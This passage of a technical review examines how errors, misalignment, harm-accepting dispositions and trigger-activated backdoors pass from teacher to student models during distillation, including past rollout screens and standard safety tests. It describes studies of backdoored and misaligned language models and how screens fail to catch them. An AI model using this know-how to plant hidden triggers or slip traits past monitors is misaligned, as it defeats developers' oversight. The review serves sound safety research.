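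When the error was very rare in the student, extrapolation usually had no effect within 42 steps, even though the target gave the error most of the probability. The exception was one run in which the smallest Qwen3.5 student came to make the error about 71% of the time.

Amplification also affected an error that nobody had planted. The training software added to the prompts an empty reasoning section that the models had not seen in fine-tuning. With these prompts, a teacher left out the list's opening bracket in 22.4% of samples and the student in 4.6%. None of the ten runs at λ = 1 broke down, but two of ten did at λ = 1.4 and all three did at λ = 2, with most of their answers unusable. The problem disappeared when the researchers corrected the prompts.

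Developers have a reason to use extrapolation despite these risks. On AIME mathematics problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, raising λ from 1 to 2 improved accuracy from 39.6% to 45.4%. Extrapolation also made the answers longer. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, many were cut off, and accuracy fell from 37.3% to 32.1%.

### Behaviour that runs through a whole response

The planted errors all begin at a single token, but a habit such as the choice of language affects every sentence. In the Spanish-reasoning experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter teacher received science questions with a correct worked answer and an instruction to reason only in Spanish. Its 1.5-billion-parameter student received only the questions. GPT-5 judged the language of 1,000 answers from each student, including answers to medical and arithmetic questions that were not part of the training.

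As described earlier, the student stayed mostly in English only when it trained with reverse KL on its own text. Reverse KL alone was not enough, so training on its own English text must have helped keep it in English.

The reason may differ from the one for the shortened lists. The faulty list teacher favoured stopping after the seventh item even when the student had written the first seven. If Piskorz and colleagues' explanation is right, the Spanish teacher's scores on English text did little to push the student towards Spanish, and longer training might not change the result. They ran each condition only once and didn't test the explanation directly.

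Li and colleagues also found one case where reverse KL passed on rare behaviour very quickly. They distilled a mathematics teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using about 57 times as much training as in the list experiments, counting both the learning rate and the number of prompts. They then looked for short phrases typical of the teacher. For phrases that never appeared in 1,024 samples from the starting student, the typical gap between student and teacher closed by 97%. Phrases that were rare at the start transferred about as well as common ones.

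This is consistent with the student-probability factor, because a phrase can be rare even when each of its words is a likely choice. Most of the phrases consisted of words the student already used. The student's answers also became about six times as long, which gave each phrase more chances to appear. But the result limits what a developer can conclude from the list experiments. They cover planted errors at single decisions, in students of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and natural habits of style or reasoning may pass to the student much sooner.

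### What to measure before and after distilling

Li and colleagues recommend measuring how often the student already makes each of the teacher's errors before distillation begins. The developer first has to find those errors, and many evaluations can miss them because they use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token. A teacher that closes a list early with probability 0.2 will never do so under greedy decoding, because continuing is still more likely, and the faulty teachers' greedy answers looked correct.

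Greedy decoding can also miss the error in the distilled student. After forward KL passed the error to the Qwen3 student, 99.7% of its greedy answers were still valid. Greedy decoding revealed some damage in the Llama and Olmo students, but a developer can't rely on it. Random sampling at the temperature used in deployment is a better test.

Scoring rules can hide errors too. Li and colleagues looked at 13 sets of training runs or checkpoints, each with at least one healthy model and one that mostly produced broken output. When they chose the model with the best ranking quality, measured only on readable answers, they picked a broken one in 62% of the sets, compared with 30% for a random choice. The 62% figure is uncertain because there were so few sets. When they counted every unreadable answer as zero instead, they avoided the broken models in all 13.

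Measuring rates as low as 0.1% requires many samples. A student that makes an error once in 1,000 samples has a 45% chance of making none in 800, roughly the number that Li and colleagues used in most of their tests. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. To estimate the lowest starting rates for Qwen3, the researchers drew about 300,000 samples from each student.

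If the developer knows where the error would occur, the software can check for it with less compute by reading the student's probability of the wrong token directly at a fixed set of prefixes. At the seventh-item choice, the average log-odds of closing the list were −12.9 for the clean Qwen3 student, −9.1 for the student with an error rate of 0.051% and −7.8 for the one at 0.11%. Under full-vocabulary reverse KL, this measure was still rising at step 42, when the error had barely appeared in the samples. The measure is too noisy to detect small changes, since identical runs differed by about 1.5, and it can only track errors that the developer already suspects.

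A clean result after a short run is therefore weak evidence that nothing will transfer. All eight of the longer sampled-token Qwen3 runs had error rates below 10% at step 84, and three of them later reached the teacher's rate. Even zero errors in 800 samples can't rule out a true rate of 0.3%, and the Qwen3 student acquired the error within 42 steps when it started from a lower rate than that. If the developer distils that student again from a teacher with the same fault, the student may start the second run with a habit it didn't have at the start of the first.

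## Traits that pass through harmless student text

A shortened list or an altered database query is visible in the rollout where it occurs, but a student can also acquire a teacher's general traits from text that shows no sign of them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026). In one experiment, a teacher that favoured owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. Students trained on numbers, code or worked reasoning from a misaligned teacher also became misaligned, giving harmful or untruthful answers.

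### Why a shared starting point matters

In those experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start with identical weights. Its main idea is easiest to see for a student that matches the teacher's full next-token probabilities.

Suppose that training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. At each prefix, let J be the matrix of how fast each logit changes with each weight, so the teacher's logits now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's probabilities, its weights move in proportion to

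Δ = Σ JᵀFJd

where the sum runs over the prefixes and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ depends only on the student's probabilities, p. The overlap between the two movements is

d · Δ = Σ (Jd)ᵀF(Jd)

Each term is the variance of the teacher's logit changes under the student's probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about and whoever wrote it. If d came from one gradient step towards liking owls, the student's step can't make it worse at that goal, and will usually make it slightly better.

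Forward and reverse KL give the same formula here, because they are nearly equal when the two models are close. But the argument assumes identical starting weights, a small change to the teacher and a single small step of plain gradient descent. Real training takes many steps, usually with a different optimizer. The theorem doesn't predict how far a trait will pass, and it doesn't cover models with different starting weights.

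### A misaligned teacher scores ordinary answers

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether misalignment passes from teacher to student when the student writes all the text. They made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model on 4,100 bad answers of one kind, such as medical advice or summaries about sport. The twelve kinds covered three topics and four tasks.

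The student started as the same aligned model. It wrote up to five answers to each of 240 harmless prompts across 29 topics. The teacher scored only the sampled tokens, using reverse KL. Two other students trained off-policy on the teacher's answers to the same prompts, after a judge model had removed misaligned and incoherent answers. One was fine-tuned on the text, and the other was trained to match the teacher's whole distribution with forward KL.

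The judge then rated answers to test prompts of all twelve kinds. This table gives the percentage that were misaligned but coherent, averaged over the twelve teachers:

| Model | Teacher | Fine-tuning on teacher's text | On-policy distillation | Matching the distribution on teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 36.0 |
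| Qwen3, 14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 39.7 |

On-policy students reached nearly four-fifths of their teachers' rates, although the teachers wrote none of the text they trained on. The small differences between the last two columns mean little. A separate breakdown of the Llama results by epoch reversed the order, with 42.2% for on-policy distillation and 43.5% for distribution matching.

How much misalignment passed to the student depended much more on the teacher's task than on the topic. Llama students of teachers misaligned on tutoring gave misaligned answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 17.7% for students of teachers misaligned on summarisation. The teachers' own rates differed similarly, at 69.4% and 22.7%.

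One possible explanation is that the student already writes occasional bad answers and the teacher's scores reinforce them, as happened with the planted errors in *ErrOPD*. In one set of tests, 6.7% of the Llama model's answers were misaligned before distillation.

To check this, Askin and colleagues added a rollout screen. Before each update, the judge removed every rollout that didn't score above 60 out of 100 for both alignment and coherence. This was stricter than the test itself, which counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment. The screen kept 80% to 85% of the rollouts, and the students ended up about as misaligned as before:

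| Model | With the screen | Without the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo | 33.8% | 34.4% |

Screening the rollouts did not stop the misalignment from passing to the student, even though the teacher, using sampled-token scoring, gave direct feedback only on words in rollouts that the judge had approved.

The approved text was harmless only by the standard of the judge model, which also measured the results. Some of the prompts asked for advice or tutoring, and an answer that scored 65 may still have contained slightly poor advice that the teacher could reward. A stricter screen might therefore have done better, although the experiment provides no evidence of this.

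### Changing the prompts but not the teacher

Mathematics problems leave less room for bad advice. Askin and colleagues distilled four misaligned Llama teachers on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and compared the results with those from the 240 broad prompts. The test covered medical and sports prompts that asked for advice or critique. On these, the teachers were misaligned in 83.3% of answers:

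| Training | Broad prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the distribution on teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Much less of the trait passed through the mathematics responses, even though those runs had more than six times as many responses and about twice as many updates. The on-policy student's 24.5% is still well above the untrained model's 6.7%. The comparison lacks a student trained on the same problems by an aligned teacher, so some of the increase may have come from the mathematics training.

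Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines what kind of misalignment passes to the student, while the text determines how much. Their clearest evidence for the teacher's role comes from off-policy runs in which the student learned to match the teacher's full distribution on text written by another model. A Qwen3 teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced a student with an average misalignment rate of 52.8% on four test sets when the teacher wrote the text. When a model misaligned on sports summaries wrote the text instead, the rate was 51.7%, with nearly the same pattern across the four sets.

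The source of the text also mattered little in other off-policy runs. Transfer was about as strong when the aligned student had written the text before training began. With a Llama teacher, the average was 60.4% on text from a Llama model and 58.0% on text from a Qwen model. In all these runs, a reader could have inspected the text without learning which teacher would score it.

### An animal preference and a strict word screen

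A preference for one animal is easier to screen for than bad advice, because a word list can cover most of the ways to mention the animal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teachers such a preference by fine-tuning them on about 8,000 invented documents that treated an animal, such as the bear, as everyone's favourite. Most of the models were versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model without chat training.

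The students continued 20,000 short extracts of ordinary web text, abstracts and forum posts, writing up to 128 tokens each time. The loss was full-vocabulary reverse KL. Control students had a teacher fine-tuned on similar documents that mentioned no animals.

The screen worked at two points. When the researchers collected the prompts, it rejected any document whose opening contained one of 238 words, including the names of 98 animals. This removed 3,126 documents, or 13.5% of those checked. During training, it left a continuation out of the loss if it contained any of the following:

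- the target animal's name or an associated word (for bear, there were 22, including "grizzly" and "teddy")
- a longer word that contained the name as a token, such as "bearish"
- the name of any other listed animal, or a word associated with one
- a general word such as "animal", "creature" or "wildlife"

In one set of runs, the screen removed about 25% of the students' continuations and about 4% of the controls'. The students' removal rate rose during training as they took on the preference, so a developer watching it could have noticed that something was wrong.

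A larger model then looked for references, however subtle, that the word list had missed. It flagged 0.29% of the surviving continuations from students and 0.09% of those from controls. The screen had therefore removed nearly all visible references to the animal.

The preference still passed when Tang and colleagues varied whether the teacher and student had the same starting weights and the same pretraining data or data order. In every combination, all the students gave the target animal a higher probability than their controls did. In a wider test with larger models and other model families, the bear preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A few hundred distinct samples, each reused many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

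The trait could still get past the text screen because full-vocabulary scoring compares the two models' probabilities for "bear" at every position, even when the word never appears. To see how much this mattered, Tang and colleagues ran a separate test using forward KL on the teacher's ten most likely tokens, with 43 animal-name tokens removed from the calculation. Transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear when the teacher and student came from the same model. There was almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model.

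A shared starting point may therefore matter most for the part of the signal that doesn't involve the animal's name. The off-policy experiments, in which students trained on a teacher's number sequences, also suggest this. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when the teacher and student were the same model, compared with 0.8 points when they differed in starting weights and data order. In the on-policy runs, which scored the animal's name directly, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

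The strength of the teacher's preference doesn't reliably predict how much of it will pass to the student. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start left the teacher about equally biased but substantially reduced transfer.

### A teacher from another model family

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied a trait closer to a real safety concern. They trained two teachers from Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. They then tested both teachers and the original model on ManagerBench, where a model must choose between achieving an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of cases, the original model in 50.6% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%.

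In the on-policy experiment, the students wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions, and one of the three teachers scored the sampled tokens with reverse KL. One student was an older Qwen model. The other was Granite, IBM's model, which belongs to a different family and uses a different tokenizer. The table shows how often each student then avoided harm:

| Student | Scored by harm-accepting teacher | Scored by original Qwen3-32B | Scored by harm-avoiding teacher |
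|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite 4.1, 8B | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

For both models, the difference between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers was statistically significant. Most of the difference came from the students of the harm-accepting teachers. For Qwen2.5, the harm-avoiding teacher's student was almost identical to the original teacher's student.

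The gaps of 7.4 and 9.1 points were much smaller than the 27.7 and 23.5 points from fine-tuning on the teachers' correct answers to reasoning questions. Askin and colleagues found the opposite order. The two kinds of run in *Imprinting* used different sets of questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. Different starting models may also have weakened the on-policy transfer.

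Transfer between model families also depended on which teacher and student were paired. Granite students showed little difference in harm avoidance when their teachers were built from Mistral-Small. Tang and Yen tested those teachers only off-policy.

Standard refusal tests would have given little warning. The harm-accepting teacher did not comply with harmful requests significantly more often than the original model, and the off-policy students showed no consistent change on those tests either. Further safety training removed only part of the difference. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39.3% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the original teacher's student.

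### A numerical task hidden in ordinary words

Subliminal learning can transmit more than preferences. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher model trained to imitate a small neural network with random weights that turned four whole numbers into four others. Nobody could know this function in advance, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it well.

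The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions. The researchers removed every example that contained a digit or a word from the task prompt. One student trained on the remaining text. Another trained with forward KL to match the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. The filter also removed digits and task words from those tokens. Both runs were off-policy distillation, and both students started from the teacher's base model.

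The measure was R², the share of variation in the correct outputs that a model's answers explain:

| Model or method | R² |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student that matched probabilities | 0.38 |
| Simple linear formula fitted to the task | 0.27 |
| Student trained on sampled tokens | 0.00 |

The student that matched probabilities learned part of the function from text about other things, while the student that trained on the words alone learned only to answer with four numbers. Repeating the probability-matching experiment with two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

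The contrast doesn't hold for every skill. Training on sampled text alone raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, although it had no effect on a student from another model family. A conditional behaviour also passed through sampled number sequences, but this took 50 times as much data as matching the teacher's probabilities.

In these experiments, a sampled token was one word chosen by the teacher. Sampled-token scoring in on-policy distillation also gives the teacher's probability for the student's word, which is more informative. The failure in *Beyond Owls* is therefore weak evidence that this scoring would block such a task. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test on-policy distillation, so it is unclear whether reverse KL would transfer a task like this.

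### Why traits may pass more easily than facts

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that reverse KL teaches isolated facts poorly. Traits probably transfer more easily because a trait slightly changes the probabilities of many ordinary words, whereas a missing fact depends on a large change to the probability of one unlikely word.

Suppose the student gives a common word a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.52. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the gradient for the common word's logit is about −0.020 under both reverse and forward KL. For the name of the hazardous technique, with a student probability of 0.0001 and a teacher probability of 0.90, the reverse-KL gradient is only about −0.0011. Under reverse KL, the teacher's slight preference for a common word therefore produces a gradient about 18 times as large as its near-certainty about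 the technique's name, and a long answer may contain hundreds of such common words.

These pushes add up only if they change the shared weights in a consistent direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this for students fine-tuned on text from teachers told to prefer an animal. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. One such vector largely reproduced the teacher's preference, and the student learned a similar vector during training. The gradients contained a small but consistent component in that vector's direction.

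Undoing the change that training made along the student's vector removed over half of the student's new preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the training text, the student hardly picked up the preference.

A disposition that affects medical advice may also affect advice about money or sport, so training on many different answers can push the student in a related direction. Training on other text probably helps much less with an isolated fact, such as one digit in an invented table, because few other words in the student's answers would push its weights towards that digit.

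How far this explains on-policy distillation is still conjecture. Blank and colleagues studied students trained on teacher-written text, and none of these experiments gave one teacher both a trait and an isolated fact and compared how well each passed to the student on-policy. The screened runs by Askin and colleagues fit the explanation, because training on scores for acceptable answers made misaligned answers more common, but the researchers didn't measure the weight changes.

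Other findings complicate the picture:

- A single steering vector doesn't explain everything. One that Dubiński and colleagues fitted directly to the random-network task matched the student on ordinary inputs. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, its R² fell to 0.11, while the student's was 0.29.
- The signal may not be spread evenly. In off-policy runs, Tang and Yen left out the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different words. This reduced the gap between their students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5. Many of these were ordinary words such as "how" and "held".
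- The optimizer's role remains disputed. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent, but Tang and colleagues did when they used a much higher learning rate.

The explanation also suggests that some traits will be hard to pass on through reverse KL. A habit of reasoning in Spanish requires words that a student answering in English almost never writes, and that habit mostly failed to pass through on-policy distillation. Traits that appear as a slight preference among words the student already uses should pass more easily, and they are harder to notice in any one rollout.

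### Safety can pass the same way

The same channel can also improve a student. Askin and colleagues started with misaligned students and used the original aligned model as the teacher, again on the broad prompts. On-policy distillation and both off-policy methods brought the students close to the original model's low rate of misalignment.

The teacher could make the students safer even with harmful text that a screen would have rejected. In off-policy runs that matched the full distribution, the researchers reused 800 of the bad answers that had originally misaligned each student. The average rate of misaligned answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% for Qwen3.

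Alignment therefore passed more completely than misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training made alignment easier to restore than to remove. If so, the result may not apply to a student without that training.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* provides some evidence on students with ordinary pretraining. The students answered prompts from the teacher's safety pretraining data, and the teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM, scored the students' most likely tokens with reverse KL. All the models then received the same conventional safety training. When the researchers later fine-tuned a distilled student the same size as the teacher on school arithmetic, the success rate of attacks on it rose by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 points for a student that had received only the conventional safety training.

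The distilled student also scored 48.20% on general ability tests, compared with 27.42% for its teacher, so it gained robustness without losing as much ability. SafeLM also improved larger Llama students, even though they use a different tokenizer. The prompts were about safety, so these students could have learned directly from relevant examples. The result therefore doesn't show that safety passes through unrelated text.

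## Hidden conditional behaviour after harmful rollouts are removed

The traits in the previous section appeared on ordinary test prompts, so a developer could have found them by testing the finished student. A backdoor is harder to find because the student behaves normally until a prompt contains the cue. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor still passes to the student when a screen removes the student's harmful rollouts.

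### The screened runs

Each teacher answered harmful requests when the prompt contained its cue and usually refused them otherwise. The students were ordinary instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Two of the four teacher-student pairs came from the Llama 3.2 family, one from Qwen2.5 and one from Qwen3. Each student wrote one answer of up to 128 tokens to each of about 9,600 prompts, and the teacher scored it with full-vocabulary reverse KL.

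The researchers varied the exposure, the share of training prompts that contained the cue, and measured two rates on harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests with the cue that the student answered harmfully, and the false trigger rate is the same share for requests without the cue. The difference between them, the conditional gap, measures how far the behaviour depends on the cue.

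Without a screen, an exposure of 0.5% (about 48 prompts) produced attack success rates of 31.7% to 71.7%, depending on the pairing. At 2% (about 192 prompts), several pairings exceeded 60% and the highest reached 89.2%.

In the screened runs, the researchers removed every rollout judged harmful before the teacher scored the rest. Attack success and the conditional gap still rose with exposure, and the curves resembled those of the unscreened runs. The paper plots the screened results for all four pairings but doesn't give the rates, so screening may have weakened the effect somewhat.

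Fu and colleagues conclude that the student can acquire the backdoor from the teacher's probabilities without writing harmful answers. In their screened runs, Askin and colleagues found a similar result for misalignment that appears without a cue.

### How a refusal can teach the student to comply

After screening, the rollouts left from cued prompts are mostly refusals, but these can still pass on the backdoor. Suppose the first word of an answer can only be "Sorry" or "Sure". To use invented numbers, on a harmful request with the cue, the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.90.

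Suppose the student writes "Sorry" and refuses, so the screen keeps the rollout. Full-vocabulary reverse KL still compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for both "Sure" and "Sorry" at that position. It raises the logit of "Sure" by about 0.62 and lowers the logit of "Sorry" by the same amount, whichever word the student wrote.

Sampled-token scoring has a similar effect. The teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of only 0.10, so its score is about −2.0. The update lowers the logit of "Sorry" by about 0.50 and raises that of "Sure" by the same amount, although "Sure" never appeared. Luo and colleagues describe this indirect change in their analysis of the gradients.

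To block these updates, a screen would also have to remove the refusals to cued prompts. A screen applied only to the answer can't distinguish those refusals from the ones the developer wants.

### Comparison with off-policy distillation

Fu and colleagues also compared on-policy distillation with three off-policy methods, using the 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both teacher and student. All runs had 2% exposure, 150 updates and the same learning rate, and none of them used the screen. The figures are averages with the spread between runs:

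| Method | Text | Attack success | False triggers | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | Student's | 89.2% ± 8.8 | 15.8% ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 points |
| Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | Teacher's | 56.7% ± 10.4 | 6.7% ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 points |
| Forward KL | Teacher's | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 points |
| Reverse KL | Teacher's | 53.3% ± 2.9 | 16.7% ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 points |

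The two reverse-KL runs differ only in whose text they trained on, so using the student's own text added about 36 points to attack success. The on-policy student's lead in attack success is large compared with the spread between runs. Its lead in conditional gap is less certain, because it also answered more uncued requests than the students in two of the off-policy runs.

These teachers misbehaved on at least 85% of cued prompts, so most of their fixed answers to them were probably harmful. A screen could have removed the harmful answers before off-policy training. The on-policy runs had no teacher text to screen, but the teacher's preference for a harmful answer still reached the student.

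Other off-policy experiments also suggest that a teacher's probabilities transfer more of a backdoor than its text does. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused ordinary requests when a cue appeared, and trained students on data with no examples of the backdoor. Students trained on the teacher's sampled text refused 1.72% of cued prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19% for untrained models. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions refused 31.03% on average, and the highest rate was 85.5%. Most of these results come from single runs.

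Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, found no transfer when the training prompts lacked the cue, even though their students matched probabilities as well. With a Qwen student, transfer occurred when 150 of the 3,000 prompts contained the cue, but not when only 60 did.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal sentence. Mansurov and colleagues also tried exact matching, but it gave 0% for every student because the students refused in their own words. A judge model scored one of those students at 85.5%. The models and training losses also differed between the studies. A developer therefore can't assume that removing every cued prompt would prevent transfer.

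### Removing the difference between paired prompts

To find out which part of the teacher's scores mattered, Fu and colleagues paired each cued prompt with one that had the same meaning but no cue. They then replaced the teacher's two sets of probabilities with a single shared set. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the teacher's log-probabilities with and without the cue, the shared version is

softmax( (ℓ₁ + ℓ₀) / 2 )

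Suppose "Sure" and "Sorry" are the only options, and the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 with the cue and 0.02 without it. The shared version gives "Sure" a probability of 0.30 in both cases. The student can still learn a general tendency to answer or refuse, but the scores no longer depend on the cue.

With this change, the student showed far less of the behaviour on cued prompts, and the conditional gap fell almost to zero in all four pairings. A second test kept the size of the difference but swapped its direction in half of the pairs, so the scores sometimes favoured refusal with the cue and compliance without it. This also weakened the link between the behaviour and the cue, and in some settings reversed it.

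The method nearly guarantees the first result, since scores that ignore the cue give the student nothing to connect with it. The result still rules out that distillation on these prompts creates the conditional behaviour regardless of the scores. The second result shows that large differences aren't enough unless they consistently point in the same direction. Both tests used ordinary on-policy runs, and the paper doesn't report them with the rollout screen, so the evidence that probabilities also carried the backdoor in the screened runs is indirect.

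### Exposure, training time and the choice of scoring

Luo and colleagues studied the same kind of backdoor without a rollout screen. Their Qwen2.5 students trained on 1,000 prompts from a safety dataset, plus 10 to 100 prompts with the cue. The runs in this table used the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position and lasted eight epochs, meaning eight passes through the data. It gives the share of cued harmful requests that each student answered harmfully:

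| Teacher and student | 1% exposure | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 3B | 2.4% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| 7B to 7B | 1.4% | 49.7% | 82.7% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 39.7% | 98.4% |
| 7B to 3B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 52.3% |
| 7B to 1.5B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 83.7% |

Transfer needed more cued prompts when the teacher was larger than the student, but the smallest student eventually reached the highest rate in the table.

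The students became safer without the cue in all of these runs, and a standard safety test would have recorded a large improvement. They gave harmful answers to between 16.5% and 33.0% of uncued requests before distillation and to less than 5% afterwards. At 3% exposure, for example, the 3-billion-parameter student's harmful-answer rate fell from 33.0% to 3.5% without the cue but rose from 32.5% to 66.1% with it.

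The result also depended on how many tokens the teacher scored and how long training lasted. These are the rates on cued requests for the 1.5-billion-parameter student with the 3-billion-parameter teacher:

| Exposure | Scoring | Epoch 8 | Epoch 12 | Epoch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Top 16 tokens | 0.8% | 18.8% | 80.9% |
| 3% | Sampled token | 1.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |
| 5% | Top 16 tokens | 20.1% | 91.3% | 96.1% |
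| 5% | Sampled token | 0.8% | 18.6% | 80.4% |

Sampled-token scoring mainly delayed the backdoor. Li, Zuo and colleagues found little difference between sampled-token and top-k scoring in mathematics, so a developer might choose top-k for convenience without realising that it can pass on a backdoor sooner.

### Why low early transfer was misleading

The clearest case is the 3-billion-parameter student at 1% exposure, which answered 32.5% of cued requests harmfully before distillation but only 2.4% at epoch 8. A developer who tested it at epoch 8, even with the correct cue, would have concluded that distillation had made it safer. The rate then rose to 44.7% by epoch 12 and about 67% by epoch 16, from the same ten cued prompts.

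Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to a lack of direct feedback. At first, many words that the teacher favours after the cue are outside the student's 16 most likely words and are seldom sampled. A run with few cued prompts also provides fewer chances to make these words more likely.

To check this, they measured how often the student's most likely token matched the teacher's at ten positions near the start of the teacher's answers to cued requests. At 1% exposure, agreement rose gradually during the first eight epochs, while the attack success rate stayed low. Both then rose more quickly. This pattern fits the explanation, but agreement with a misbehaving teacher is partly another measure of the backdoor, so the result doesn't establish the cause.

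Another process probably contributed to the early fall on cued requests. The 1,000 uncued prompts outnumbered the cued ones by 100 to 1, and the teacher favoured refusal on the uncued prompts. The student seems to have learned first to refuse all harmful requests, and only later to make an exception for the cue.

Reverse KL would then make the exception slow to start. If we treat the whole answer as a single choice between complying and refusing, the two-option formula from *ErrOPD* gives a push toward complying of about 0.27 when the student complies 2.4% of the time and the teacher 88%. The push is about four and a half times as large when the student complies 30% of the time. The formula predicts exact timing poorly, but it shows why the compliance rate can stay near zero for several epochs and then climb quickly.

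At 1% exposure, neither the 3B-to-1.5B nor the 7B-to-3B pair showed an increase within 16 epochs, and the data don't show whether longer training would have produced one. At 5% exposure, the 7B student went from 48.3% to 33.7% and then 82.7% in three successive epochs, so testing only once can underestimate the strength of an existing backdoor.

### How reliable the screen was

Fu and colleagues don't say which classifier screened the rollouts, how many it removed or how many harmful ones it missed. They used a Claude model to evaluate the finished students but don't say whether the same model did the screening.

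Checks of other automated judges give a rough range for the missing figure. In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge missed 3 of the 186 responses that people considered harmful, or 1.6%, and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge missed 26 harmful responses in a sample of 270. The paper reports this as 9.6% of the whole sample, but its other figures imply that about 195 responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

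*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared a Claude model's judgements of which responses gave harmful help with a human annotator's. Their agreement was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This supports using Claude to evaluate the students, though Fu and colleagues used a different Claude model.

Suppose a student at 2% exposure answered half of the 192 cued prompts harmfully during training. A screen with the error rates above would miss between 2 and 13 of those 96 rollouts. These few could contribute to the transfer, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. If harmful rollouts had been the main cause, removing nearly nine-tenths of them should have sharply reduced the effect, and the screened curves show no such reduction.

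The definition of harm may matter more than the error rate. The evaluation judge counted an answer as harmful only if it gave meaningful help with the request. If the screen used the same rule, it would have kept answers that agreed at the start but gave no useful detail. The teacher could then have rewarded the agreement directly. A stricter screen that kept only clear refusals would distinguish this route from the one in the "Sorry" example, but the paper reports no such run.

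### Small tests and unusual words

The evidence also comes from small tests. The averages and spreads in Fu and colleagues' comparison are consistent with three runs of 40 test prompts each, although the paper doesn't state either number. With 40 prompts, one answer changes a run's rate by 2.5 points. A 10-point difference between screened and unscreened runs could easily be chance, so the screen could still have a modest benefit even if the curves are "similar".

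Luo and colleagues appear to have used a much larger test of about 1,000 prompts, judging by their percentages, but they report no repeated runs. Neither paper tested students with more than 8 billion parameters.

The students' response may also not have been specific to the cue. Sumit and colleagues tested some of their Qwen students on requests with unrelated strings in place of the cue. These students refused 95% of requests with the real cue, 44% with unrelated strings and 4.5% of unchanged requests. Comparing only cued and unchanged requests would have suggested a backdoor that responded only to the cue. Fu and colleagues compared cued prompts with matched prompts that lacked the cue, so we can't tell from their figures whether other unusual words would also have triggered the behaviour.

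### A behaviour the student already had

Luo and colleagues' students already answered some harmful requests before distillation, so they didn't learn to do anything new from the backdoor. Without a screen, Fu and colleagues tested three other conditional behaviours that also weren't new to the students: writing like a pirate, preferring owls and giving the wrong label to a positive review. At 2% exposure, students gave the wrong label in more than 90% of cued tests with every pairing, and wrote like a pirate in 69% to 77%. Neither is something a harm classifier is meant to remove from the rollouts.

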